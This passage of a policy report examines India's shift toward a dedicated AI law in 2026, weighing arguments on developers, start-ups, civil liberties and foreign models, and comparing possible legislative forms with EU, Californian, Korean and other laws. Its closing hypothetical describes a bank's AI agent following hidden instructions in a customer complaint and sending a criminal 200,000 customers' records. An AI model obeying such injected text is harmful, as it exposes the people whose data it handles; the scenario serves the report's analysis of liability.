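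- The risks may have outgrown existing law. Krishnan made an argument of this kind in July. The response would be to fill particular gaps, by amending older acts or passing a new one.

Vaishnaw's remarks partly support each of these readings. Cybersecurity fits the argument about abilities, deepfakes fit the one about harm, and the five sectors he named fit the one about dependence. His remark in June that AI was very different from the world of the IT Act fits the argument about outdated law. He may have had all four in mind, but a law that tried to address them all would be large.

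The idea of a threshold also differs from how he had described deepfakes on 8 October, when he said their quality was improving every day, according to Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026). A risk that grows a little each day has no obvious point at which it becomes unacceptable. Someone has to decide how much risk is too much, and people who agree about the facts may disagree about that.

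The minister could hardly be expected to define a technical test in a speech, and the Guidelines did not contain one he could have used. The consultation paper would be a better place for a definition. Without one, critics cannot check whether the threshold has been crossed, and developers cannot tell which abilities or harms would bring them under the law.

#### The risks he named

The concerns Vaishnaw listed on 8 October also differ from those the government gave Parliament in December 2025. He named cybersecurity, safety, user harm, psychological disorders and deepfakes. According to EconoTimes, the government's answer to Parliament listed bias, discrimination, unfair results, exclusion and limited transparency as potential harms. Bias and transparency do not appear in the reports of his speech, though his wish to leave no section of society behind could count as a concern about exclusion.

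The government may still have been concerned about discrimination, since "user harm" is broad enough to include it and a speech is usually less complete than a written answer to Parliament. But the difference matters because a law against unfair decisions would mainly bind banks, employers and others who use AI to judge people, while a law about cyberattacks and deepfakes would focus more on the companies that build models and the platforms that spread their output.

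The reported list also did not include loss of control over AI systems, a risk the Guidelines committee had named. The closest he came to raising it was his 23 October call for human oversight.

### "Regulation", "law" and "techno-legal"

Between December 2025 and October 2026, officials used several terms for what India needed, and the terms do not mean the same thing.

| Date | Speaker | Wording | What it would allow |
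|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Prasada | No "horizontal" law required "at this stage" | Existing law, amendments and laws for single sectors |
| 3 July 2026 | Krishnan | "additional regulation or law may be needed" | New rules, an act or both |
| 8 October 2026 | Vaishnaw | "the regulations on AI", with a techno-legal approach | New rules, an act or both, along with technical controls |
| 23 October 2026 | Vaishnaw | A law and additional regulation (paraphrase) | Probably an act, with rules to fill in the details |

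Vaishnaw's remarks on 8 October were consistent with another amendment to the IT Rules. He said that the time had come for a regulatory framework and that the consultation paper would form its basis, but MeitY can make binding rules without a new act of Parliament. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) likewise called the paper the foundation of a "techno-legal regulatory framework". Vaishnaw also said that law alone could not regulate AI, which implied that law would play some part, but existing law could have been sufficient.

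On 23 October Vaishnaw was more specific. EconoTimes paraphrased him as wanting a law "and" additional regulation, whereas Krishnan had said in July, according to The Pioneer, that India might need additional regulation "or" law. The "and" may be the reporter's wording, but both EconoTimes and Hindustan Times understood Vaishnaw to be asking for a law.

An Indian official who says that AI requires laws is not always announcing a new one. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar wrote that India believed "it is necessary to enact laws" to deal with bias, misinformation and deepfakes. Below this, its *Laws to Mitigate the Risks of AI* (2026) described provisions of the IT Act and the criminal code, both of which Parliament had already passed. Vaishnaw's statement is stronger evidence that a new law is planned, because he spoke of coming up with a law and tied it to a consultation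 that had not yet begun.

Vaishnaw also used "techno-legal" differently in October, to describe what should accompany new regulation. He said that the government had "always maintained" that AI needed more than a law. That is true, but the government had previously made this point while arguing that India did not need a new AI law.

### Comparison with the Guidelines

Several of Vaishnaw's positions closely match those of the Guidelines. The main exception is the need for a new law.

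| Subject | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Vaishnaw, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate AI law | Not needed "at this stage" | Needed now | Reversed |
| Level of risk | Did not justify a separate law | Has crossed a threshold | Reversed, with no criterion given |
| Timing of new laws | Long term, after voluntary measures and amendments | Consultation within weeks | Brought forward |
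| Deepfakes | A "growing menace" that might need more legal measures | A major focus of the paper | Kept |
| Techno-legal approach | Recommended where the legal aim is clear | Must accompany any law | Kept |
| Role of industry | Voluntary measures and graded liability | Primary responsibility | Kept in general; legal effect unclear |
| Human control | Final control "as far as possible" | Oversight across AI systems and their uses | Kept, and possibly widened |
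| Skills | Training for officials, police and others | A subject of the paper | Kept |
| Computing power | Subsidised processors for start-ups and researchers | A tender for 5,000 more | Kept |
| Sector regulators | Enforce the law in their own fields | No change announced | Open |
| Technology or its uses | Regulate uses and leave the technology alone | Not specified | Open |

Vaishnaw's October statement that India needed another law reversed what officials had said ten months earlier. Rediff's *AI Regulation* reports that in December 2025 Krishnan told a meeting of the business association Assocham that the government was regulating carefully so as not to hinder innovation. He pointed out that India already had many laws.

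Whether he also contradicted Prasada's answer to Parliament depends on what kind of law he meant. Prasada had said that India did not need a law applying across all sectors, so a short act dealing only with deepfakes, for example, could be consistent with that answer. The range of subjects that Vaishnaw announced on 8 October suggests a broader law, though the bill that comes out of the consultation could still be narrower.

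The reversal is less dramatic because new laws were already the last stage of the committee's plan. Vaishnaw's proposal would bring them in earlier. If the government legislates without the evidence that the earlier stages were meant to supply, it will have to find that evidence elsewhere, such as in the consultation, foreign experience or the regulators' work with banks and brokers.

A new law could work alongside guidelines. AIGEG's duties include issuing guidelines to keep companies accountable and compliant with India's AI-related laws, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). An act could, for instance, require a hospital to test a diagnostic model before using it on patients, while guidelines explained how to choose the test cases and left the hospital some freedom in how to run the tests.

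It is less clear how the committee's principle of "innovation over restraint" fits with Vaishnaw's statements. He called safety the most important point of the consultation paper, but in the same speech he announced thousands of new processors for Indian developers. A court or regulator could not work out from either statement what to do when safety and innovation conflict, for example when a start-up says it cannot afford a required safety test. An act could exempt small companies, fund their tests or keep dangerous products off the market regardless of the maker's size.

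## The arguments for and against an AI law in India

Most of the public arguments for an AI law in India come from lawyers and commentators, and most of those against one come from industry bodies. Both sides accept that existing law has gaps, but they disagree about whether Parliament should fill them with a new act or small amendments to old ones, and about who would bear the cost. The case is strongest for a law covering the developers of AI models, whom existing rules mostly don't cover. The case for a broad act covering every use of AI is weaker, because much of the cost would fall on small companies.

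Political parties have taken less definite positions. Manish Tewari, the opposition Congress member who asked in July whether chatbots are intermediaries, also proposed a bill that would require platforms to design their services to reduce risks to children. Baijayant Panda, of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party, proposed one requiring a parent's authorisation for children under 13 to open social media accounts. Nadkarni didn't expect Parliament to take up either bill. The bills show that members of both parties are willing to regulate technology companies by statute, though they don't settle whether India needs an AI law.

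### The case for a law

#### Reaching developers

Developers make many of the decisions that determine how dangerous a model is, such as what to test and when to release it. Most of India's binding AI rules apply to companies other than developers, and MeitY cannot extend them to all developers by itself. Supporters of a law therefore conclude that Parliament must pass one.

*India's AI Legal Crisis* (Outlook India, 2026) notes that the IT Act has no provisions on machine learning or automated decisions, so courts now have to stretch it to fit disputes about AI. In May, Pavan Duggal, the technology lawyer who criticised the Guidelines in 2025, called existing law inadequate (The Tribune, *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate*). In September he asked for laws on AI agents and said no country had passed one specifically about them (Chundawat, 2026, *India Urged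 to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty*).

Duggal supported his demand by forecasting that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, might arrive within months. His case does not depend on that forecast, because if an AI agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster, the customer already needs to know whether to sue the bank, the developer or both.

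Opponents can reply that general law already applies to developers. A victim can sue for negligence, and the Calcutta High Court has taken the provisional view that OpenAI has no safe harbour for what ChatGPT writes. This is a good reply on who should pay for harm. But a lawsuit starts after the harm, and nobody can use one to make every developer test its models before release. The argument for a law therefore still holds for harm that money cannot repair, such as an attack on a power grid.

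#### Making commitments enforceable

Duggal also argues that people in India tend to act only when the law compels them, so voluntary guidelines often achieve little. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) adds that guidelines cannot give anyone a binding right. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool, for example, cannot use the AI Governance Guidelines to demand an explanation.

A survey by the business software company ServiceNow provides some evidence of how Indian organisations act when they are not compelled. It covered 4,500 senior leaders, 350 of them in India, and found that 22% of the Indian organisations had the governance frameworks they needed to manage AI, while 54% were deploying AI agents. The Pioneer's *Only 22% Indian firms have AI governance* (2026) reported the results in September, ten months after MeitY published the Guidelines.

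ServiceNow's survey shows that many companies adopted AI faster than they learned to control it. ServiceNow did not compare these companies with similar ones under a binding law, so the survey cannot establish whether a law would have changed this. More than half of the Indian respondents also named regulatory and compliance complexity as a concern.

The advantage of voluntary agreements is that a government can conclude them quickly with companies its laws might not reach. On 29 September President Donald Trump and leading technology firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Indian industry experts told PTI that India should build its own framework, suited to its languages and its focus on applications, instead of copying the accord. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build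 Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026).

#### Replacing a patchwork

Courts and sector regulators have been making AI policy case by case. *Regulation By Injunction* (Verma and Luthra, 2026) says that AI reached the courts before India had fully decided how to govern it. A judge can order a platform to remove one cloned voice, but cannot consult the public or design a system for everyone whose voice might be cloned. Sector rules don't cover every business. A stockbroker that uses a faulty chatbot answers to SEBI, while a travel agent using the same chatbot has no comparable regulator.

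Nadkarni suggested in August that a central law could bring some structure to these principles, sector rules and court orders. A panel at Jindal Global Law School disagreed. Bose, Paladugu and Sharma (2026) record the concern that India's data protection and competition regulators already overlap in policing how companies use data. The panel feared that a separate AI law would add to this overlap, and preferred to let experts in each sector write their own rules.

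Both conclusions can be right about different parts of the problem. The travel agent's customers need a rule where none exists, while a company that answers to two regulators for the same database needs to know which one takes precedence. An AI law would help that company only if Parliament wrote the answer into it, and could make matters worse by adding a third regulator.

#### Certainty for companies

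A company that knows its duties can design a product around them and tell investors what compliance will cost. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology developers in India and elsewhere, states this argument best, though it opposes a broad law. In a letter of 16 July, it told Vaishnaw that developers need to know what the law permits, what requires safeguards and what it forbids. Otherwise, it warned, they filter too much or withdraw features.

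In a study by the consultancy Oxford Economics, 61% of start-ups in India, Malaysia and South Korea said regulatory uncertainty made it harder to raise capital.

An act would not bring certainty at once, however. The DPDP Act, for example, is taking nearly four years to come fully into force. During such a wait, a start-up knows that duties are coming but may not know exactly what they are. An act would provide certainty only if it is clear and the ministry writes the detailed rules promptly.

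#### Weight in international talks

Some supporters want a law partly for its effect abroad. The Hindustan Times opinion article *The door is open* (2026) argues that India should use this opportunity to set an example for emerging economies. Duggal similarly said India's actions would set a benchmark for the Global South. In January, the think tank Strategic Foresight Group recommended using the country's large market to make foreign AI providers comply with India's demands. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) described the goal as turning India from a "rule-taker" into a "rule-maker".

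India's market gives it this influence with or without an AI law. An act could add credibility. Companies persuaded MeitY to drop its permission requirement in 2024, but a foreign company could not persuade a minister to drop a duty that Parliament had enacted. Other governments will copy an Indian law only if it works, though, and a poor one could damage India's reputation as a regulator. Influence is therefore a weaker reason to legislate than the gap in the law over developers.

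### The case against a law

#### The pace of technology

Opponents expect Parliament to write duties for AI systems that companies have already replaced, because acts are slow to pass and amend. In December, MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the consultation paper ran late, according to Hindustan Times. Similar developments could also make a detailed act obsolete.

The DPDP Act shows how a general rule can fit AI badly. It exempts personal data that people have made public themselves or that someone else was legally required to publish. A developer with billions of web pages would have to check whether either exemption applied to each item, but the pages often don't show who uploaded the data. BasisPoint Insight's *India's Global AI Vision Needs Reform at Home* calls such checking unrealistic and the burden disproportionate for smaller firms.

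Supporters can answer that Parliament should put the lasting duties in the act and leave technical details to rules. The duty to test a dangerous model can stay the same while the tests change. This answers much of the objection, but it leaves important decisions to the ministry. Pattanaik is wary of that because a ministry can reverse rules as easily as it makes them, without a vote in Parliament.

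#### Costs for start-ups

Compliance has fixed costs. A ten-person start-up may need the same legal advice as a company with a thousand employees, and has much less revenue to pay for it. The Association for Competitive Technology says broad liability also falls harder on small developers, who respond by offering fewer features. It warns that even regulatory sandboxes can exclude small companies if meeting the reporting duties takes a dedicated compliance team.

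The most detailed evidence comes from Oxford Economics' *Digital regulations and the startup ecosystem in Asia*, published in May 2026. The study combined interviews and economic modelling with a survey of 1,550 people in the start-up business across the three countries, including some at venture capital firms and incubators. Among start-ups, 74% said digital regulation had raised their compliance costs, and 66% said it had diverted resources from innovation.

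Fintech News Singapore's *Digital Regulations in Asia Drive Up Costs for Startups* gives figures by age and size, which support the claim that newer companies suffer more:

| Reported effect of digital regulation | Newer or smaller start-ups | Older or larger start-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on staff costs | 77% of those without revenue | 58% of those with revenue above US$50 million |
| Delays to innovation | 67% in their first year | About 48% after more than ten years |
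| More trust from customers | 33% in their first year | 56% after at least ten years |

Digital Prosperity Asia, an outside organisation, commissioned the study, and the start-ups reported their own costs. A more basic limit is that the questions covered all digital regulation, including data and cybersecurity rules. Paladugu's *When It Comes to Startups & Sovereign AI* reports that 44% of the 550 Indian participants named data governance and digital trust as a primary hurdle, ahead of AI regulation. The study is good evidence that badly designed rules can hurt young companies, but it cannot show what an unwritten AI law would cost them.

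Other surveys differ on how much regulation matters. The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, surveyed 308 people and organisations in the AI business and found that their main constraints were a shortage of skilled workers and a lack of standardised data, according to Rediff's *Report Highlights Key Challenges For India's AI Growth* (2026). In another report, 39% of organisations named regulatory and compliance challenges as the top barrier to integrating AI, ahead of cost and infrastructure. Business Today's *AI regulation in India becomes strategic priority as enterprise adoption rises* (2026) covered those results in April, before any minister had asked for a law.

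IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026) reports that Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India, praised the government on 13 October for regulating without stifling innovation or investment, five days after Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper. He also called AI governance critical. But IBM, a large AI supplier, can afford lawyers more easily than a start-up can, so his approval does not answer the worry about small companies. Parliament could better address that worry by limiting the heaviest duties to the developers of the most capable models, which few start-ups build.

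#### Foreign models

Indian companies mostly build applications on technology from elsewhere. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly 65% of the market for computing power, according to a study that ProMarket's *India's AI Market Regulation Risks Falling on Dated Ideas* (2026) discusses. Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* (2026) reports that 96.2% of Indian developers rely on open-source tools. An Indian law on frontier models would therefore apply mainly to companies whose staff and computers are abroad.

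How much this matters depends on how a model reaches India. If a foreign developer sells subscriptions to Indian customers, a court could order Indian firms to stop paying it. But a developer that puts an open-weight model online may have no business in India. Parliament could then place duties only on the Indian company that uses the model, and that company may be unable to fix the model's faults.

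A foreign developer could also keep its best model out of India to avoid the duties. Supporters can reply that most companies would not give up such a large market over a safety test, especially if they already run similar tests elsewhere. That is plausible if the test is cheap, but less so if the law imposes unlimited liability.

#### Shortage of regulators

To enforce an act, a regulator would need specialists who can test frontier models, and AI companies can usually pay them far more than a government can. Pattanaik, who supports a law, concedes that governments across the Global South find it easier to acquire AI than to build the legal machinery to govern it, and that building this machinery is less well funded. If the regulator cannot check test results, careless companies will submit worthless reports while careful ones pay for real tests.

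The same shortage would also be a problem for opponents who want sector regulators to supervise AI, because the RBI, SEBI and the regulators in every other sector would need specialists. One central team might use scarce experts better, and Pattanaik notes that the IndiaAI Safety Institute already gives the government technical skills it lacked two years ago. The shortage is a reason to start with a few duties that officials can check.

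#### Targeted amendments

Nasscom favoured relying on existing statutes and amending them where there were real gaps before considering a new law for all sectors. When the Guidelines appeared in November 2025, Nasscom said their rejection of a separate law was a "near-verbatim reflection" of its position, according to Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control*.

Nasscom has since concentrated on other subjects. In June 2026 it held a consultation with the UN human rights office and called for "practical implementation" of AI governance, as Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reports. IANS's *Tech industry seeks AI transformation fund, tax reforms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reports that Nasscom's requests for the next budget covered AI-led transformation, cybersecurity, tax and jobs.

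Krishnan openly changed his position in July. Seven months earlier, he had said he preferred to avoid a new law "unless you absolutely have to", as Outlook Money's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* reported. The Association for Competitive Technology still wanted the government to use existing law where it fits and write targeted rules for real gaps. It asked the government to place duties on whoever can reduce a risk and to keep safe harbour for companies that do not control how others use a system.

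Amendments work well for a gap inside an existing act, such as the unclear definition of an intermediary. They are not much faster than a new law, since Parliament must pass them too. An amendment to the IT Act that made developers test their models, created penalties and appointed an inspector would contain much of what a separate AI law would.

Some supporters want a law that does more than an amended IT Act sensibly could. BasisPoint Insight's *India's AI Reckoning* calls comprehensive legislation overdue and says it should protect workers in a country with limited social safety nets. Retraining and unemployment support would not fit easily into an act about electronic records and online platforms.

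### The civil-liberties objection

Even critics with no wish to protect AI companies may fear an AI law, because MeitY, the government ministry that would draft it, has repeatedly sought more control over online platforms. A duty to prevent "misleading" AI content could suppress satire of a minister as well as fraud, especially if an official decided what was misleading and platforms faced penalties for disagreeing.

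Digital-rights groups already had reason for concern. The Indian Express had reported that MeitY's talks on safe harbour also covered closer supervision of social media platforms. SFLC.in (2026), which had opposed the draft IT Rules in the spring, issued a statement after the report, on 6 November.

The other half of the objection is that the government might exempt itself. The DPDP Act already lets the central government exempt state bodies on grounds such as security and public order. In July, SFLC.in (2026) drew attention to reports that the authorities had continuously monitored everyone at protests around Jantar Mantar in New Delhi. An AI law that restricted facial recognition in shops but exempted the police would not protect people at such protests.

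Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a computer system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner who had a similar name. The system, Samagra Vedika, wrongly cut off thousands of families, and no law required officials to explain or recheck its decisions. Government use of AI is likely to grow. According to Nadkarni, Krishnan said ministries had submitted about 762 suggestions for where to apply it.

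Pattanaik concludes from this case that India needs an AI law, provided that it holds the state to the same standard as business. Supporters can add that the lack of an act has not kept the government's powers small. In July MeitY questioned WhatsApp about a planned username feature, fearing it would help impersonators. Nadkarni writes that the episode led people to ask whether the government was using safe harbour to approve products before launch. An act could at least define such a power, give companies a right of appeal and put the matter to a vote.

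This rebuts the view that having no AI law is the safe choice, but it does not show that the government would write the law Pattanaik wants. Ministers have little reason to limit their own agencies, and a governing majority could pass a bill that restricts companies but exempts the police. Someone who worries mainly about state power could reasonably support a law in principle and oppose the bill MeitY drafts.

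### Facts and priorities

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but others would continue because people weigh safety, growth and freedom differently.

| Question | Kind of dispute | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Are developers already liable under general law? | Fact | Final court rulings, including the trial of IndiaMart's case against OpenAI |
| What would a law cost start-ups? | Fact | Estimates for specific duties in a draft bill |
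| Would foreign developers comply or leave? | Fact | Their behaviour in countries with similar duties |
| How much harm does AI already cause in India? | Fact | Incident reports collected in the same way across sectors |
| Should the government act before a serious incident in India? | Priority | A political decision about how much risk to accept |
| How much growth is worth giving up for safety? | Priority | A political decision, with cost estimates as a guide |
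| Should police and welfare agencies follow the same rules as companies? | Mainly priority | A decision about state power, informed by cases such as Samagra Vedika |

The evidence on harm is particularly thin. IBM classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated, according to Nadkarni, but that figure doesn't cover wrongful loan refusals or bad medical advice. Even with a complete count of harms, Parliament would still have to decide how to treat a rare disaster that has not happened yet. Two people could agree that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone shut down a power grid and still disagree about whether every developer should pay for tests to prevent it.

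## The forms an Indian AI law could take

By 6 December 2026, MeitY had published neither a draft AI law nor the promised consultation paper. Officials' remarks, bills by individual members of Parliament and foreign laws suggest five possible forms: a broad act with duties graded by risk, a narrow act for developers of frontier models, a short framework act, an AI chapter in a replacement for the IT Act, or an act on deepfakes and harm to users. Parliament could also combine them. A narrow act would close the largest gap in existing law, the lack of duties on developers, with the fewest new rules. But it would do little about deepfakes, the subject Vaishnaw spoke about most.

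### A broad act with duties graded by risk

A broad act would sort uses of AI by how much harm they can do. It might ban a few uses, set strict duties for others, such as testing and record-keeping for tools that screen job applicants, and leave the rest, such as spam filters, alone. The parliamentary committee that asked for a comprehensive law in March came closest to proposing this form. A broad act would also suit the range of subjects that Vaishnaw announced in October.

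The best-known example is the EU's AI Act. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer AI in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Its most detailed duties are for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. In July 2026 the EU amended the act and postponed those duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the revised dates:

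| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Labels for deepfakes, notices that a user is talking to a chatbot, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
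| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, a year later than planned |

According to Cooley, the delay happened mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. India would have the same problem. Parliament could require a hiring tool to be fair, but somebody would have to decide how to measure fairness for each kind of job, in many languages and with regard to caste, which European standards have little reason to cover. The Indian government has said it will not copy the EU's act, but it could still borrow the idea of grading duties by risk.

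### A narrow act for frontier developers

A narrow act would place duties only on the developers of the most capable models and leave banks, hospitals and employers under existing law. The clearest hint of this approach came in July, when IANS reported that policymakers were working on a framework that would address the risks of frontier models while leaving start-ups and research institutions enough flexibility.

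California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and its heaviest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks
- publish a report when they release a new frontier model
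- report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- protect employees who report serious dangers.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers do not need permission to release a model, and the model does not have to pass any particular test. Khaitan & Co report that in March 2026 the White House called for a unified federal framework that would override state AI laws, so the act may not last in this form.

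The EU's act contains similar duties. Developers whose models may pose "systemic risks" must address the danger of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The largest foreign developers already prepare safety plans and incident reports for regulators in the EU and California. India could ask for the same documents, which would make a narrow act less work than it might seem. India would still need experts who could judge the plans.

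### A framework act that leaves detail to rules

Parliament could instead pass a short act that states the main duties and names an authority, and let the ministry set the rest by rules. No Indian official has publicly proposed this, but it would suit Krishnan's wish for a law that can keep pace with the technology, and Parliament took a similar approach with the DPDP Act.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since 22 January 2026, has three parts: transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems (Eichen, 2026, *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The government sets many of the details by enforcement decree, such as which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials designed the act primarily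 to help the domestic industry grow.

The Korean science ministry is operating a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally defer investigations and fines under the act, according to the US government's International Trade Administration (2026). Chambers and Partners' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) explains that even afterwards, a company that breaks the rules on high-impact AI will be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the problem. A company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI can be fined without first receiving such an order.

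Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in effect since September 2025, is lighter still. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan. The government can investigate harmful uses and advise companies, which have a duty to cooperate, but the act contains no fines. According to Khaitan & Co, the plan is meant to make Japan one of the most AI-friendly countries in the world.

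An Indian version of the Japanese act would change little, since India already has a coordinating body and voluntary guidelines. The Korean model would give MeitY more power, including over developers, but how much more would depend on the wording. A power to require "testing of models for dangerous cyber abilities" would be limited to such testing, while a power to make rules "for the safe use of AI" could later let the ministry impose almost any duty. People who worry about MeitY's use of advisories would have good reason to insist on the narrower wording.

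### An AI chapter in a new IT Act

The government proposed a replacement for the IT Act long before it considered a separate AI law. In March 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, presented plans for a Digital India Act in Bengaluru. The plans included different rules for different kinds of online company, a review of whether intermediaries should keep their safe harbour, and a system for defining, testing and regulating "high-risk AI systems".

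MeitY did not publish a bill before the 2024 election, and the act was still pending in November 2025. Parliament dealt with some of the act's subjects separately, passing the DPDP Act in 2023 and an online gaming act in 2025. AI provisions could still become part of this revision, as Nadkarni suggested in July 2026, although Krishnan spoke that month of a separate law.

A single new act would let Parliament decide in one text what an intermediary is, whether a chatbot counts as one, and what the chatbot's developer must do if it does not. With two acts, a company might be an intermediary under one and a developer under the other, with conflicting duties. But safe harbour is one of the most disputed subjects in Indian technology law, and disagreement over it could delay the AI provisions for years.

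Vietnam has tried both methods. Its National Assembly included a chapter on AI in a law on the digital technology industry in June 2025, then replaced it six months later with a separate AI law. The new law took effect on 1 March 2026. According to Khaitan & Co, the duties it imposes vary with an AI system's risk and the stage of its life cycle.

### An act on deepfakes and user harm

The government could also limit the law to the harms that voters notice most. Vaishnaw made deepfakes and psychological harm prominent subjects of the planned consultation. In August a parliamentary committee backed stricter laws on deepfakes and asked for an examination of licensing for AI content creators, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). Licensing would be a drastic step, because a student might need the government's permission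 to make a satirical AI video about a minister.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. India's IT Rules already give platforms only two hours. An Indian act of this kind would overlap with the February amendment to those rules, but it could add compensation for victims, new offences and duties for the makers of AI tools.

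The EU's December ban shows how a law can reach toolmakers. Cooley explains that a company may not offer a system designed to make sexual deepfakes without consent, or a system without adequate safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The ban applies before anyone uploads an image, while most of India's rules start with the platform that hosts it.

For psychological harm, the closest foreign example is the draft rules on "digital humans" that China's internet regulator published in April 2026. According to Khaitan & Co's summary, the rules would ban services from offering virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18 and require them to intervene when users show suicidal tendencies. A similar Indian duty would cover text-only chatbots, which the February amendment does not cover. It would also require companies to monitor private conversations for signs of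 distress, which many adults would resent.

Karnataka, the state that includes Bengaluru, has drafted a law of this kind. Its bill would require labels on AI-made content, penalise misuse, give platforms 24 to 48 hours to act on harmful content and create a state regulator. If other states followed with different deadlines, platforms would have a reason to support a national act.

### Bills by individual members

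Several members of Parliament have already introduced bills on AI. A *private member's bill* is one that a member other than a minister proposes, and Parliament has not passed one since 1970. None of these has become law:

| Bill | House and date of introduction | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence (Protection of Rights of Employees) Bill, 2023 | Rajya Sabha, February 2025 | Workers' rights when employers use AI |
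| Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill, 2025 | Lok Sabha, December 2025 | Surveillance, biased decisions and duties for developers |
| Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024 | Lok Sabha, December 2025 | Consent, penalties and a national task force |
| Bill to amend the IT Act | Rajya Sabha, December 2025 | Offences of online harassment and misuse of deepfakes |
| Artificial Intelligence (Human Health and Medical Education) Regulation Bill, 2026 | Rajya Sabha, February 2026 | Human oversight of medical AI and a regulator for it |

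The most ambitious proposal is the ethics and accountability bill by Bharti Pardhi, a member of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The central government would appoint an ethics committee with experts in law, data science and human rights. According to Bar and Bench's *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore*, the committee would have to approve any use of AI for surveillance, and it would have to review systems used in policing, lending and hiring before deployment. Developers would have to disclose their data sources, explain decisions that affect individuals, audit their systems regularly and withdraw any system with significant bias until they had corrected it.

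India has thousands of lenders and far more employers, so the committee could not review all their systems carefully. It might approve them with little scrutiny or keep companies waiting for months. The discrimination clause may also be weaker than it looks. SCC Online's *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025* summarizes it as prohibiting decisions based "only" on race, religion or gender. Under that wording, a lender could argue that its model was lawful because it considered religion together with income.

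Shrikant Shinde of Shiv Sena, a party allied with the BJP, introduced the deepfake bill. It would require consent for synthetic content and set strict penalties, according to Telangana Today's *Bill to regulate deepfakes tabled in Lok Sabha* (2025). The bill defines a deepfake as AI content that deceptively shows a person saying or doing something they did not, according to Digital Policy Alert's *India*. This definition is narrower than the IT Rules' definition of AI-made content, which also covers invented events such as floods.

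Introducing a bill proves little about its support. The Parliament of India's *The Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024* records in a few lines that Shinde asked for leave, the house agreed, and he introduced the bill. Some bills do not get that far. Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026) reports that a BJP member planned another proposal in August 2026, with penalties for misusing deepfakes. On 7 August, adjournments kept members from introducing two scheduled private bills, including Baijayant Panda's on children's accounts, according to Hindustan Times' *Children under 13 could be barred from making accounts on social media* (2026).

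### A security breach at a bank

Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that reads customers' complaints and corrects their account details. An Indian bank connects the agent to its customer database. A criminal submits a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, sending him the records of 200,000 people. He uses the records to empty some of their accounts.

Existing law places nearly all the duties on the bank. It must report the incident to CERT-In within six hours. The RBI has advised banks to restrict what an agent can reach, and its draft guidance on model risk expressly covers models that banks buy from others, according to Nadkarni. The RBI's customer protection rules also require banks to refund many unauthorised payments. The developer owes the bank whatever their contract provides, and perhaps damages for negligence.

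The table shows how each form of law might change this. Without an Indian draft, the answers are inferences from the foreign laws.

| Form of law | Duties before the breach | Who must report | Who pays | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad act | Bank and developer, if the act treats the agent as high-risk | Bank, and probably the developer | Bank refunds customers; either company may be fined | An AI authority together with the RBI |
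| Frontier act | Developer must assess the model for dangerous abilities and weaknesses; the bank's duties stay the same | Bank; developer if the breach is serious enough | Bank refunds customers; developer may be fined | A central body with experts on models |
| Framework act | Whatever the ministry has required by then | Depends on the rules | Bank refunds customers, unless the act allows rules on liability | MeitY or a body it chooses |
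| New IT Act with an AI chapter | Depends on the chapter, which could also settle the developer's legal status | Both companies could report to CERT-In | Parliament could divide liability in the same act | MeitY, CERT-In and the RBI |
| Deepfake act | No new ones, because nobody made a deepfake | Bank | Bank refunds customers | RBI and CERT-In |

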